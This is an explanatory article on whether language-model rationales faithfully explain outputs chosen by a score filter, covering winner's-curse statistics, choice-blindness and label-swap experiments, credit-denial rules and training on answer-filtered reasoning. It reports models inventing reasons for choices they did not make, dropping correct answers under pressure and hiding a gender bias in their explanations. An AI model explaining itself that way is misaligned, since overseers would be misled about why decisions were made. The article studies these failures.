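# Model-written reasons for outputs that a performance filter selected

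## Why an output was proposed, why it was kept, and why it works

Many AI systems generate several versions of an answer, a data analysis, a computer program or a trading rule, measure how well each one does, and keep the version with the best result. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) then often writes the explanation of the chosen version. People who approve or use the output tend to read that explanation as an account of why the system chose it. Statistical research on results selected because they looked good bears on whether they should, as does computer science research on whether an explanation matches the process behind a decision.

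Suppose a company wants a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to flag customer emails that are complaints. A language model writes 20 candidate classifiers. A script runs each one on 200 correctly labeled test emails and keeps the most accurate. A language model then writes a paragraph on why the system chose this classifier. The model that writes the candidates is the generator, the script is the filter, and the paragraph is the rationale. The overseer is the manager who reads the rationale and decides whether to use the classifier, though in some systems the overseer is another program.

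Suppose candidate 13 wins with 152 correct answers out of 200, or 76%. The rationale might be that the classifier uses pairs of words as well as single words, so it catches phrases such as "not happy", and that it ignores very rare words, so it does not learn chance patterns in its training data. Most managers would find this convincing, and it could be true. But "why this classifier?" combines three different questions: why it was proposed, why it was kept, and why it works.

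The reason for proposal is whatever led the generator to write a classifier with word pairs. It lies in the prompt, the model's training text, and the random draw that makes a language model respond differently to the same request. The reason for selection is whatever led the filter to keep candidate 13 and drop the other 19, which is that candidate 13 scored highest. The reason for success is the feature of candidate 13 that causes it to perform well on emails in general, if it does. That might be the word pairs, or it might be that most complaints in the test set came through one web form with a distinctive footer. There might also be no such feature, because candidate 13 might be no better than the rest.

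The script's decision depends on a candidate's score and very little on its design. The script would still keep candidate 13 if its code were entirely different but its score stayed at 152, and would drop it if the code stayed the same but the score fell to 140.

If word pairs raised the candidate's score, they helped it get through the filter, but its selection doesn't show that they raised the score. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait, which occurs when the individuals that have it do better on average, from selection *for* the trait, which occurs when having it causes them to do better. The script selected a classifier with word pairs. Finding out whether the word pairs raised its score would take an experiment, such as rewriting candidate 13 without them and scoring both versions on new emails. "It scored highest of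 20" fully explains why the filter kept the candidate, but it doesn't explain why the candidate scored well.

### What a selection process explains

Sober's own example is a school that admits to a certain room only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why the room contains only children who read at that level, but not why any one of them does. The explanation for that lies in the child's parents, teachers and books. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, gives a more everyday example. Rose prefers blue-eyed partners, which explains why all her partners have had blue eyes. But Thom, her current partner, had blue eyes before they met and would have had them whatever Rose liked.

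Sober held that natural selection is limited in the same way, a claim that has been controversial for four decades. Helgeson (2015) explains in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* that, on Sober's view, selection may well explain why an organism with some trait exists rather than a different organism without it, but it cannot explain why this very organism has the trait rather than lacking it. Candidate 13 fits this description closely. If the script had kept the lowest scorer, candidate 13 would have contained the same code, and the company would have thrown it away.

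The philosopher Karen Neander replied that this picture suits a single round of sorting but misses what happens when selection repeats, because the survivors of one round are the raw material of the next. Her example is a lottery in which one tries to match seven numbers between 1 and 30. Drawing all seven afresh each time takes about 22 billion attempts on average. If one keeps each correct number and redraws only the others, the average is about 76, according to a formula that Arthur (2026) derives for this kind of search in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*. Selection then changes which tickets turn up, in addition to sorting the finished ones.

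Neander also identified a limit to this reply. If beads of different sizes are poured into a cylinder containing a series of meshes, each finer than the one above, only the smallest beads reach the bottom. They seem to have gone through many rounds of selection, but the last mesh alone would have given the same result, and the process created nothing new. The email system is this kind of sieve, and more tests on the same 20 candidates would not change that.

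Suppose the company gives candidate 13 back to the generator, asks for 20 improved versions, and repeats this for thirty rounds. The filter's decision in the first round becomes part of the reason for proposal in the second, since the generator writes classifiers with word pairs because the previous winner had them. If candidate 13 won by luck, later versions will still use word pairs, and a rationale for the final winner may well describe them as a deliberate choice.

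Philosophers have not settled whether Neander's point refutes Sober's. Witteveen sides with Sober. Helgeson argues that each camp needs a theory of what counts as the same individual in a different history, and that Neander's allies have yet to supply one. The dispute matters little for software because, as Arthur notes, Sober agrees with Neander that adaptations arise through selection that builds on earlier selection. So an overseer who wants to know how a feature got into a program produced over many rounds has to look at the earlier rounds.

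### How much of the top score is luck

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best measured score among many to exceed the winner's true performance. It is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose each of the 20 classifiers is right on 70% of emails in the long run, and their errors on the test are independent. A score on 200 emails then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. Any one classifier has about a 7% chance of scoring 75% or more, and the chance that the best of the 20 does so is roughly three in four.

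The average top score is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a bell curve. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximate formula for *n* draws: (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean. For *n* = 20 this is 1.87, so the expected top score is 70 + 1.87 × 3.24, or about 76%, which is what candidate 13 scored. Its 152 out of 200 is therefore what one should expect from the luckiest of 20 identical classifiers, and on the next 200 emails it would most likely fall back to around 70%.

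Adding candidates makes the problem worse, though slowly. With 200 candidates, the expected top score is about 79%. Adding test emails helps a good deal. With 20 candidates and 2,000 emails, the expected top score is about 72%.

Real candidates rarely match these assumptions. All 20 take the same test, so many of them get the same difficult emails wrong, and these shared errors make it harder for one candidate to pull ahead by chance. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected top score drops from 76% to about 74%. Candidates also usually differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this situation for systems that rewrite their own instructions, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, as large as the noise. The top score then averages about 79%,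 while the winner's true accuracy averages about 74%. Only half of the apparent lead is real, which is why statisticians shrink measured gains. Keeping the top scorer is still sensible here, but its score overstates its accuracy.

The effect can be large in working systems. Hu and Tang let language models revise their own instructions and keep whatever scored better. When 16 items were used for choosing, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

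*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-sized counterpart to the email system, in which AI agents write many solutions to Kaggle competitions, which are public machine-learning contests, and submit one. Earlier agents picked their entry by its score on validation data, the portion of the data set aside for comparing candidates. According to prior work cited in the paper, picking by the final test score instead would have raised the share of runs that win a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain is best treated as an upper bound, because picking by the test score also benefits from luck on the test, but it gives some idea of how many medals a noisy filter loses. A bug in a candidate's code can also inflate its score. When a candidate scores highest because of a bug, a rationale about its clever design will leave out the actual reason.

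AIRA2 deals with this by splitting the labelled data 80/10/10. The agents train on the 80% part. The system uses one of the 10% parts to compute the scores that guide the search, and uses the other only once, to choose the final entry. The agents never see the labels in either 10% part. With these controls, Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the decline others had attributed to overfitting over long searches came mostly from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising the data.

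Separate data guards well against chance, but it has limits when the score is a prediction rather than a measurement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate and calibrated, its historical data come from random assignment, and the analyst splits the sample properly. The option the model rates highest still achieves nothing in reality, because the model has the wrong form and that option lies in the region where its errors are largest.

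Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics concerned with drawing conclusions about a result when the same data were used to select it. Its error rates must hold for the selected result, given how it was selected. *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) points out that otherwise, estimates for the best performers tend to be too high and their confidence intervals miss the true value too often.

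### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms for judging a rationale come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. It can be either without being the other. The paper's example of an explanation that is only plausible resembles the email system. One component makes a decision, and a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces text about it. That text is likely to sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the decision was made. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome when much is at stake, as when a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also warn against asking people to rate faithfulness,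 because a reader who could tell whether an explanation matched the process would not have needed the explanation.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that influenced the decision, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. It illustrates incompleteness with an experiment by Matton and colleagues (2025), who asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model favoured a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and everything else the same, it favoured the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gender. In the sample answers, the model cited problem-solving skills to justify choosing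 the younger woman and life experience to justify choosing the older one.

Together, the two conditions require an explanation to mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this strict standard as a training target. The paragraph about word pairs fails both conditions as an account of why the filter kept candidate 13, because it omits the score and cites design features that the script never examined. Adding "it reached 76% accuracy" would fix only part of this, because the 19 rivals also affected the outcome, and without knowing how many there were, the manager cannot work out how much of the 76% to attribute to luck.

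Researchers who study a model's explanations of its own answers face a harder problem, since they cannot observe the decision process directly. They rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the results as varying across tasks and models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Many tests alter the input and check whether the answer changes, but a language model may change its answer because of a missing comma, or simply because it is run again. These difficulties apply fully to the reason for proposal, but not to the reason for selection in the email system, where the decision process is a few lines of code that anyone can read and rerun.

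Some evidence also favours model-written explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict what the first will do on a related question. For every model tested, the explanations removed between 11.0% and 36.5% of the predictor's errors. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on questions they had chosen because a planted hint had changed the answer. In that test, explanations made predictions worse, clearly for one model and within the margin of error for the other. Explanations seem to help a predictor less, or even mislead it, when a hidden influence determines the answer.

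In the email system, the score is such an influence if the rationale omits it. Suppose two people see the code and test scores of the next 20 candidates and guess which one the script will keep. One has read the paragraph about word pairs, which gives some reason to pick a classifier that uses them, even if it had the second-highest score. The other knows only that the script keeps the highest score and will be right every time, barring ties.

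## Models asked to explain choices they did not make

In the email system, a script chose candidate 13 and a language model then explained the choice. Several researchers have deliberately set up similar situations, in which they switch a choice after someone has made it, or leave it to a random draw, and then ask for reasons. Because they know what determined the choice, they can compare the explanation with the actual cause.

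### Swapped choices

The method comes from psychology. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces. On some trials they secretly handed people the photo they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about 13% of the switches at the time, and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they had not made. These reasons were no less detailed or confident than reasons for real choices, according to the magazine The Psychologist. Later interviews suggested that people had not simply been too polite to object. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

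Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with a task that AI companies use to train chatbots, in which people pick the better of two AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They did not report 91% of the 200 swaps.

Only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the swapped-in text. Another 69 described the response the person had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either ("Good response. I like it"). The 91% figure therefore doesn't measure how often participants invented reasons. In one of the 42 justifications that drew on the swapped-in text, a participant who had picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star received a different answer stating that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it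 as specific and accurate.

Wu then tested 15 language models from eight providers on 200 pairs. Each model first picked a response and gave its reasons. The follow-up message came in three versions:

- In the blindness condition, the message calmly credited the model with the wrong choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A", when it had picked B) and asked it to elaborate.
- In the sycophancy condition, the message left the model's real choice standing but argued that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider.
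- In the control condition, the message used the same calm wording with the correct choice.

When told they had chosen the response they had rejected, nine of the 15 models almost always corrected the error, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 chose response B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When told it had preferred A, it wrote that A was stronger because it directly addressed the request, and that B was confusing. Open pressure was far more effective than a false attribution, with the median model giving up its choice 91.4% of the time across the 13 models with usable data.

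Most of these models did better than the people, but they had the advantage that their first answer and the reasons for it were still in the conversation. Wu therefore ran a version in which the model's first message contained only the letter of its choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false attributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This was the most extreme case, and the increase was statistically significant in only four of the 15 models. Six still detected nearly every switch, and one became better at detecting them. Some models seem to detect a switch only when it contradicts reasons that are still in the conversation.

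A model asked to explain a filter's decision has even less information to use. It made no earlier choice that it could look up, and it is correctly told that the system chose candidate 13, so it has no error to catch. It receives only an output, a statement that this output won, and a request for reasons.

The wording of that request may still matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, about the latitudes of cities and then let it revise its answers. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, so it depended on the answer being presented as the model's own.

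In the same study, the model usually abandoned an answer presented as its own when it could detect that the answer was wrong. On an easy task, saying which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. A model reading candidate 13's code has no comparable way to tell whether the classifier deserved to win. Kumaran and colleagues measured answers and confidence, not explanations, so extending their findings to rationales is a guess. Still, asking a model why *it* chose candidate 13 probably invites more advocacy than asking why a script did.

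*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) by changing their replies as they wrote them. Whenever a model produced the word "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "rowboat", and the model had to continue from there. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than one in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted. The other remarks tended to attribute the word to something innocent, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One model apologised for writing "Rowboat" and explained what it had meant to say.

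This test is harsh because the models were small to medium-sized and the software kept corrupting their text while they commented on it, so even a correct diagnosis came out garbled. One complaint came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Still, when the models gave false explanations, they attributed the foreign word to themselves or the user, which is the natural reading of a conversation with only two participants and no sign in the text of a third.

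### Choices settled by a random draw

Even when no experimenter interferes, a language model's output can depend partly on chance. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and ordinary code outside the model then usually draws one at random. If the model gives two options roughly equal probability, the draw determines which one appears.

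Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used a guessing game to show that models can report choices they did not make. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked them to reveal their choice. Every run of the game had the same text up to that question, which put the model in the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that the other runs lacked. The answers were nevertheless spread across the ten options, and each one would have looked to a player like a revealed secret.

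Once a drawn option was in the conversation, the models' later preference matched it in about 99% of cases. Shkolnikov then asked the models why, requiring a sentence that began "I chose index N because", with the number filled in. The explanations justified whichever option had been drawn.

In a control condition, the instructions stated at the start that the model had secretly chosen option 8 because it was even-numbered. When asked to explain the choice, the models gave that reason. Models can therefore report a reason when there is one, which is evidence against the objection that they are just bad at this kind of question.

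The control does not demonstrate introspection, because the instructions contained the reason and the model only had to repeat it. The explanation came from the text so far in both conditions, but without the stated reason that text contained only an outcome. The game is also a toy, and the scoring rule extracted the option number from each sentence, so the game is a better test of whether explanations matched the choice than of what the reasons were like. The control is still mildly encouraging for the email system. If the prompt states that the script kept candidate 13 because 152 was the highest of 20 scores, the model has a true reason to repeat, though it may also add a paragraph about word pairs.

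In another experiment by Shkolnikov, models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about how many entries of a certain kind it contained, but a random selector outside the model chose which answer to return. The selector returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the model had given the true answer a higher probability in most of the tested cases. A reader of the transcripts would have blamed the model for the false answers. A performance filter also operates outside the model, though not at random, and the candidate it keeps may not be the one the generator would have rated highest.

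Some software routinely has models explain choices they did not make. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes a simulation of a population of AI agents in which each agent writes a rationale, while the software draws its action separately. In the runs where other agents could read the rationales, the action contradicted the rationale in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions by honest agents, and the software discarded the rationale. The model wrote a new one to fit the action in 11.0% of all 92,874 decisions, and the rationale was left blank in 16.2%. About one in eight of the explanations that other agents could read was therefore written after the decision to fit the action. The paper openly calls these post hoc justifications.

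Researchers can also impose an answer by altering a model's internal activity. Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) finds that the final answer can often be detected in a model's internal activity before this passage begins. The experimenters altered that activity to push the model toward a wrong answer and then read the reasoning. In some cases the model made up facts that supported the imposed answer. In others the facts were right but the answer didn't follow from them, and quite often both the facts and the logic were wrong. The altered models therefore did not reliably produce a convincing argument, which is somewhat reassuring for an overseer who checks the reasoning.

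### Reasons for a model's own choice

A model might be expected to explain a choice better if it made the choice itself. Rastogi (2026) tested this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* When a model rejects an option, it often names something the option lacks. If that was the reason, adding what was missing should sometimes change the model's decision.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It was given short profiles of six films and picked one. When asked which film it had ruled out and why, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010, then repeated the original question. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence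 of similar length in the same place did not change the model's original choice. The sentence about the director's death was false, but that doesn't matter here because the model's stated reason was only that the profile lacked the information.

In the first part of the main experiment, three models answered questions with four options. Only the relevant sentence moved the choice to the edited option on 25 items, and only the irrelevant one did on 7. The odds ratio is therefore 25/7, or 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). The result held after the Holm correction, which makes each test stricter when a study runs many of them (here twelve), and after the removal of any one model. It concerns a small share of cases, since the two sentences led to the same outcome on nearly 350 other items.

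Rastogi had designed the study mainly to detect how the same two sentences affected a third option that the model had never mentioned. If a missing date of death counts against a film, supplying one should help any film that lacks it. For the third option, the count was 17 to 6, which would pass an ordinary significance test (p = 0.035) but not the corrected one (p = 0.24). With six options, the pattern reversed: the effect on the unmentioned option passed, though only because of one model, and the effect on the named rival failed. Neither effect was replicated in a second set of three models.

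In the study's clearest result, with six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi put it in the named rival's profile than when the same sentence went into the third option's profile, by 36 items to 9. The rival is usually the runner-up, so almost any change to its profile may be enough to alter the choice. A changed choice alone is therefore poor evidence that the stated reason mattered, though this effect can't explain the 25-to-7 result, where both sentences went into the same profile.

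Another reason for caution is that the relevant sentences read more naturally in context than the irrelevant ones. In the third of items where the two were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile did contain the fact that the model called missing. Models explained a rejection with such a complaint on 72.5% of items when asked, but on only 20.8% when not asked, and they were no more accurate in one case than in the other.

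These findings are weak evidence that a model's reasons are somewhat connected to its own choices. Its reasons are less likely to be connected to a filter's choices, since the script selects only by score. Testing the claim that candidate 7 lost because it ignored word pairs would require adding them to the candidate and rerunning the filter.

### Judges that see misleading labels

Many AI developers now use language models as judges, to decide which of two texts is better and explain the verdict. The model explains its own choice in this case, but something irrelevant may influence both the choice and the explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open-weight judges by changing only the labels on the texts. In most of their experiments, a single model had written both texts as paraphrases of one summary. The labels might attribute one text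 to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers hid the labels, swapped them, or replaced them with a badge that carried no information. Because the texts stayed the same and the judges ran without randomness, any change in the output had to come from the labels.

When a judge gave its verdict directly, followed by a short explanation, it almost never declared a tie, even though the two summaries had the same content. This result is telling, and it needed no labels. The judge named a winner and gave reasons, but like a rationale for the luckiest of 20 identical classifiers, those reasons describe a difference in quality that barely exists.

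When misleading labels left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues found that the explanations still changed a great deal. The paper reports a change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), computed from embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. These values are hard to take literally because, by the paper's own formula, 0.75 would mean that the embeddings of the two explanations pointed in largely opposite directions. That hardly ever happens with two short texts about the same summaries, and the same measure gives values between 0.08 and 0.28 elsewhere. The reported figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines.

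Most of the rewriting did not follow the labels either. Even for Mistral-7B, the most susceptible judge, only about 43% of explanations were closer in wording to what the label suggested than to its opposite, and for three of the five judges the figure was 10% or less. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the explanations are unstable than that they rationalise the label. Instability is still a problem for an overseer, because a judge can reach the same verdict on the same two texts and give noticeably different reasons for it.

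As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues propose that the judge write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, before it states any preference. The notes are then locked, the judge scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. When the summaries were equivalent, these judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases. In another test, the researchers showed judges swapped labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave direct verdicts changed them 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with locked notes.

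Giving the judge a list of criteria without locking any notes was less useful, and sometimes harmful. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges with a list were more likely to echo the padding in their explanations than judges without one, perhaps because the list let them justify length as "completeness". All these figures come from single runs on one kind of task, without confidence intervals, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

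Locked notes help because the judge's verdict depends on them. In the email system, writing the reasons before the scores are known would stop a model from tailoring them to the winner, but the reasons still would not affect the decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have had to explain decisions of this kind for half a century. A scoring model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above a cutoff, and a separate procedure determines which reasons to list in the rejection letter. As in the email system, one process makes the decision and another explains it, though a lender need not use a language model for either.

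Lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B spells out this duty and requires lenders to state their "principal reasons". The official commentary, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. A lender that gives a reason its model never used breaks the rule, even if the reason is plausible. Lawmakers hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that applicants would learn where they fell short or spot errors in their records.

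The rule is still in force. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible agency, issued guidance stating that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with other guidance. A final rule in April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results alone. Shanklin and colleagues report that the final rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

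Lenders can rerun the scoring model on altered applications as often as they like, which gives them an advantage over anyone trying to explain a language model's choice. But these reruns don't settle whether a letter explaining a decision is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the decision was made, because there are several reasonable ways to run the test and they can favour different letters.

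Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. It compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. The procedure changes the reference applicant's details into the refused applicant's one factor at a time and records how much each change moves the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each factor. The factors with the largest averages go into the letter.

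Their example has four factors and a risk score in log-odds, a scale on which separate effects add up. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3, and having many recent credit inquiries adds 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter.

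The same numbers can be used to compare three possible letters under four tests: the two just described, plus comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness corrects both named factors together and measures how far the score falls. Sufficiency keeps the named factors as they are, sets everything else to the approved applicant's values, and measures how much of the score remains.

| Reasons in the letter | Sum of Shapley shares | Sum of falls when each is corrected alone | Fall when both are corrected together | Score from these two factors alone |
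|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | **8** | 4 | 4 |
| Credit history and delinquency | 5 | 7 | **7** | 3 |

Each letter ranks first under at least one test. The model used every factor the letters list, and the arithmetic is correct. The tests disagree because listing "short credit history" leaves the claim about the model unclear. It could mean that this factor contributed heavily to the refusal, that changing it would help, or that it would have hurt the application on its own. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone decides which of these claims the explanation is making.

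One method in the law's official commentary compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. That supports using a reference applicant who barely qualified, whereas the Wells Fargo illustration uses a much stronger one, at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure. A different reference can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The commentary gives no such guidance on joint effects, and it expressly exempts lenders from describing how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

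The test that helps applicants most names whatever would lower the score furthest if corrected alone, but it can miss problems that occur together. Suppose a model adds a penalty when *either* of two problems is present, and an applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this test gives neither problem any weight, and the letter might mention neither. The Shapley method can instead omit a problem that would lower the score if corrected alone. If the heavy credit use in the example was a reporting error, the applicant could have removed 4 points by disputing it, but the letter about delinquency and inquiries gives the applicant no reason to check.

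## Reasoning kept because its final answer was right

A language model that solves a problem usually writes a chain of thought before its answer, whereas a lender writes its reasons after refusing an applicant, and the model in the email system writes about candidate 13 after the script has chosen it. The chain of thought already exists when a filter decides which response to keep, and it may have helped produce the answer, but in many systems the filter checks only the answer.

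The standard method is best-of-n sampling, in which a system puts the same question to a model n times, scores the responses and returns the highest-scoring one. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists majority votes, reward models (trained to predict how good a response is) and other judges among the usual ways of scoring. With a majority vote, the system returns a response with the most common final answer. The user sees the working and answer from that one response, and usually doesn't see the other attempts.

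Developers use the same method to build training data. They take questions that have an answer key, sample many traces (written-out chains of thought, each with its answer), keep those whose answers match the key, and train the model on them.

### Training on traces that reached the right answer

*STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), began the practice of training a model on its own reasoning when the final answer was right. The researchers gave GPT-J, a small open model, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. Software discarded the reasoning that led to wrong answers. The researchers trained the original model on the rest, used the improved model to write the next batch, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. They never checked the reasoning itself, and assumed that it was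 better when it led to a right answer than when it led to a wrong one.

The model learns nothing in this loop from questions it always gets wrong, so STaR adds a step the paper calls rationalization. For each failed question, the prompt marks the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. One example in the prompt is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct, followed by reasoning that a grocery cart makes the most sense. The software then removes the hint, so the training data look as if the model had found the answer by reasoning.

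Such a trace starts as a justification of a choice made elsewhere, like the explanations in the previous section. But training on it teaches the model to write similar text before it answers, so the text can affect the answer. Training on these traces improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 68.8% without the hinted traces and 60.0% for a model trained on answers alone.

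Better accuracy doesn't mean that the reasoning traces are sound, and with five options a pure guess passes the filter 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers with arguments that explained nothing. For a question about how John's feet touched the ground when he ran very fast, the model's rationale was that the answer must be a way of running different from John's, that running is light-footed, and that the answer was therefore "lightly". Crowdworkers nevertheless preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones for the same questions. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not as evidence that the model explained as well as a person can.

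Developers still train models on reasoning written backward from the answer. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a separate model to write such reasoning and tested it on Countdown puzzles, which involve combining four numbers to reach a target. On puzzles that the original model had solved in at most a quarter of its attempts, training on the backward-written traces raised its success rate from 8% to 19%. Korman kept a trace only if the original model reached the right answer when given that trace. As Korman acknowledges, a trace that simply repeated the answer would also do well on this check.

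### What an answer check leaves in

Suppose that on some problem a share s of a model's traces are sound and reach the right answer, and a share f reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The rest are wrong, and the filter removes them. Of the traces it keeps, the flawed share is

f / (s + f).

On an easy problem with s = 30% and f = 10%, the share is 10/40, or 25%. On a hard problem with s = 2% and f = 4%, it is 4/6, or 67%. The filter keeps no wrong answers in either case.

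The number of samples does not appear in the formula. A thousand draws on the hard problem yield about 20 sound traces and 40 flawed ones, and ten thousand yield about 200 and 400. More draws do raise the chance that at least one passes, from 6% with one draw to about 98% with 64 independent draws. Someone who measures only the answers would see a large improvement, but two-thirds of the traces that the system returns on this problem would still be flawed.

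When a set mixes easy and hard problems, extra draws can even raise the share of kept traces that are flawed. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, with the same numbers as above, and one passing trace is kept per problem. With a single draw, most kept traces come from easy problems, and 30% of all kept traces are flawed. With 64 draws, nearly every hard problem also contributes a trace, and the flawed share rises to about 46%.

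Changing how the model samples can also change s and f. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more correct answers by raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. This produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and models trained on them did worse. In arithmetic, the written steps became nonsensical.

The answer check doesn't test whether reasoning is unfaithful or flawed, where "flawed" means that the argument doesn't support the answer. Unfaithful reasoning isn't necessarily flawed, since a model could recall an answer from its training text and then write a valid derivation that had nothing to do with how it got the answer.

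### How often the reasoning is flawed

The share of flawed traces rises with problem difficulty. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems. The share was 18.8% for the MATH competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two harder sets.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people graded solutions picked by best-of-n sampling. As n grew, the numbers of right answers and sound solutions both rose, but a gap between them remained. Harder problems again had a larger share of flawed solutions. Size mattered less than specialisation. On competition problems, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a smaller share of flawed solutions than a general model with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical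 errors.

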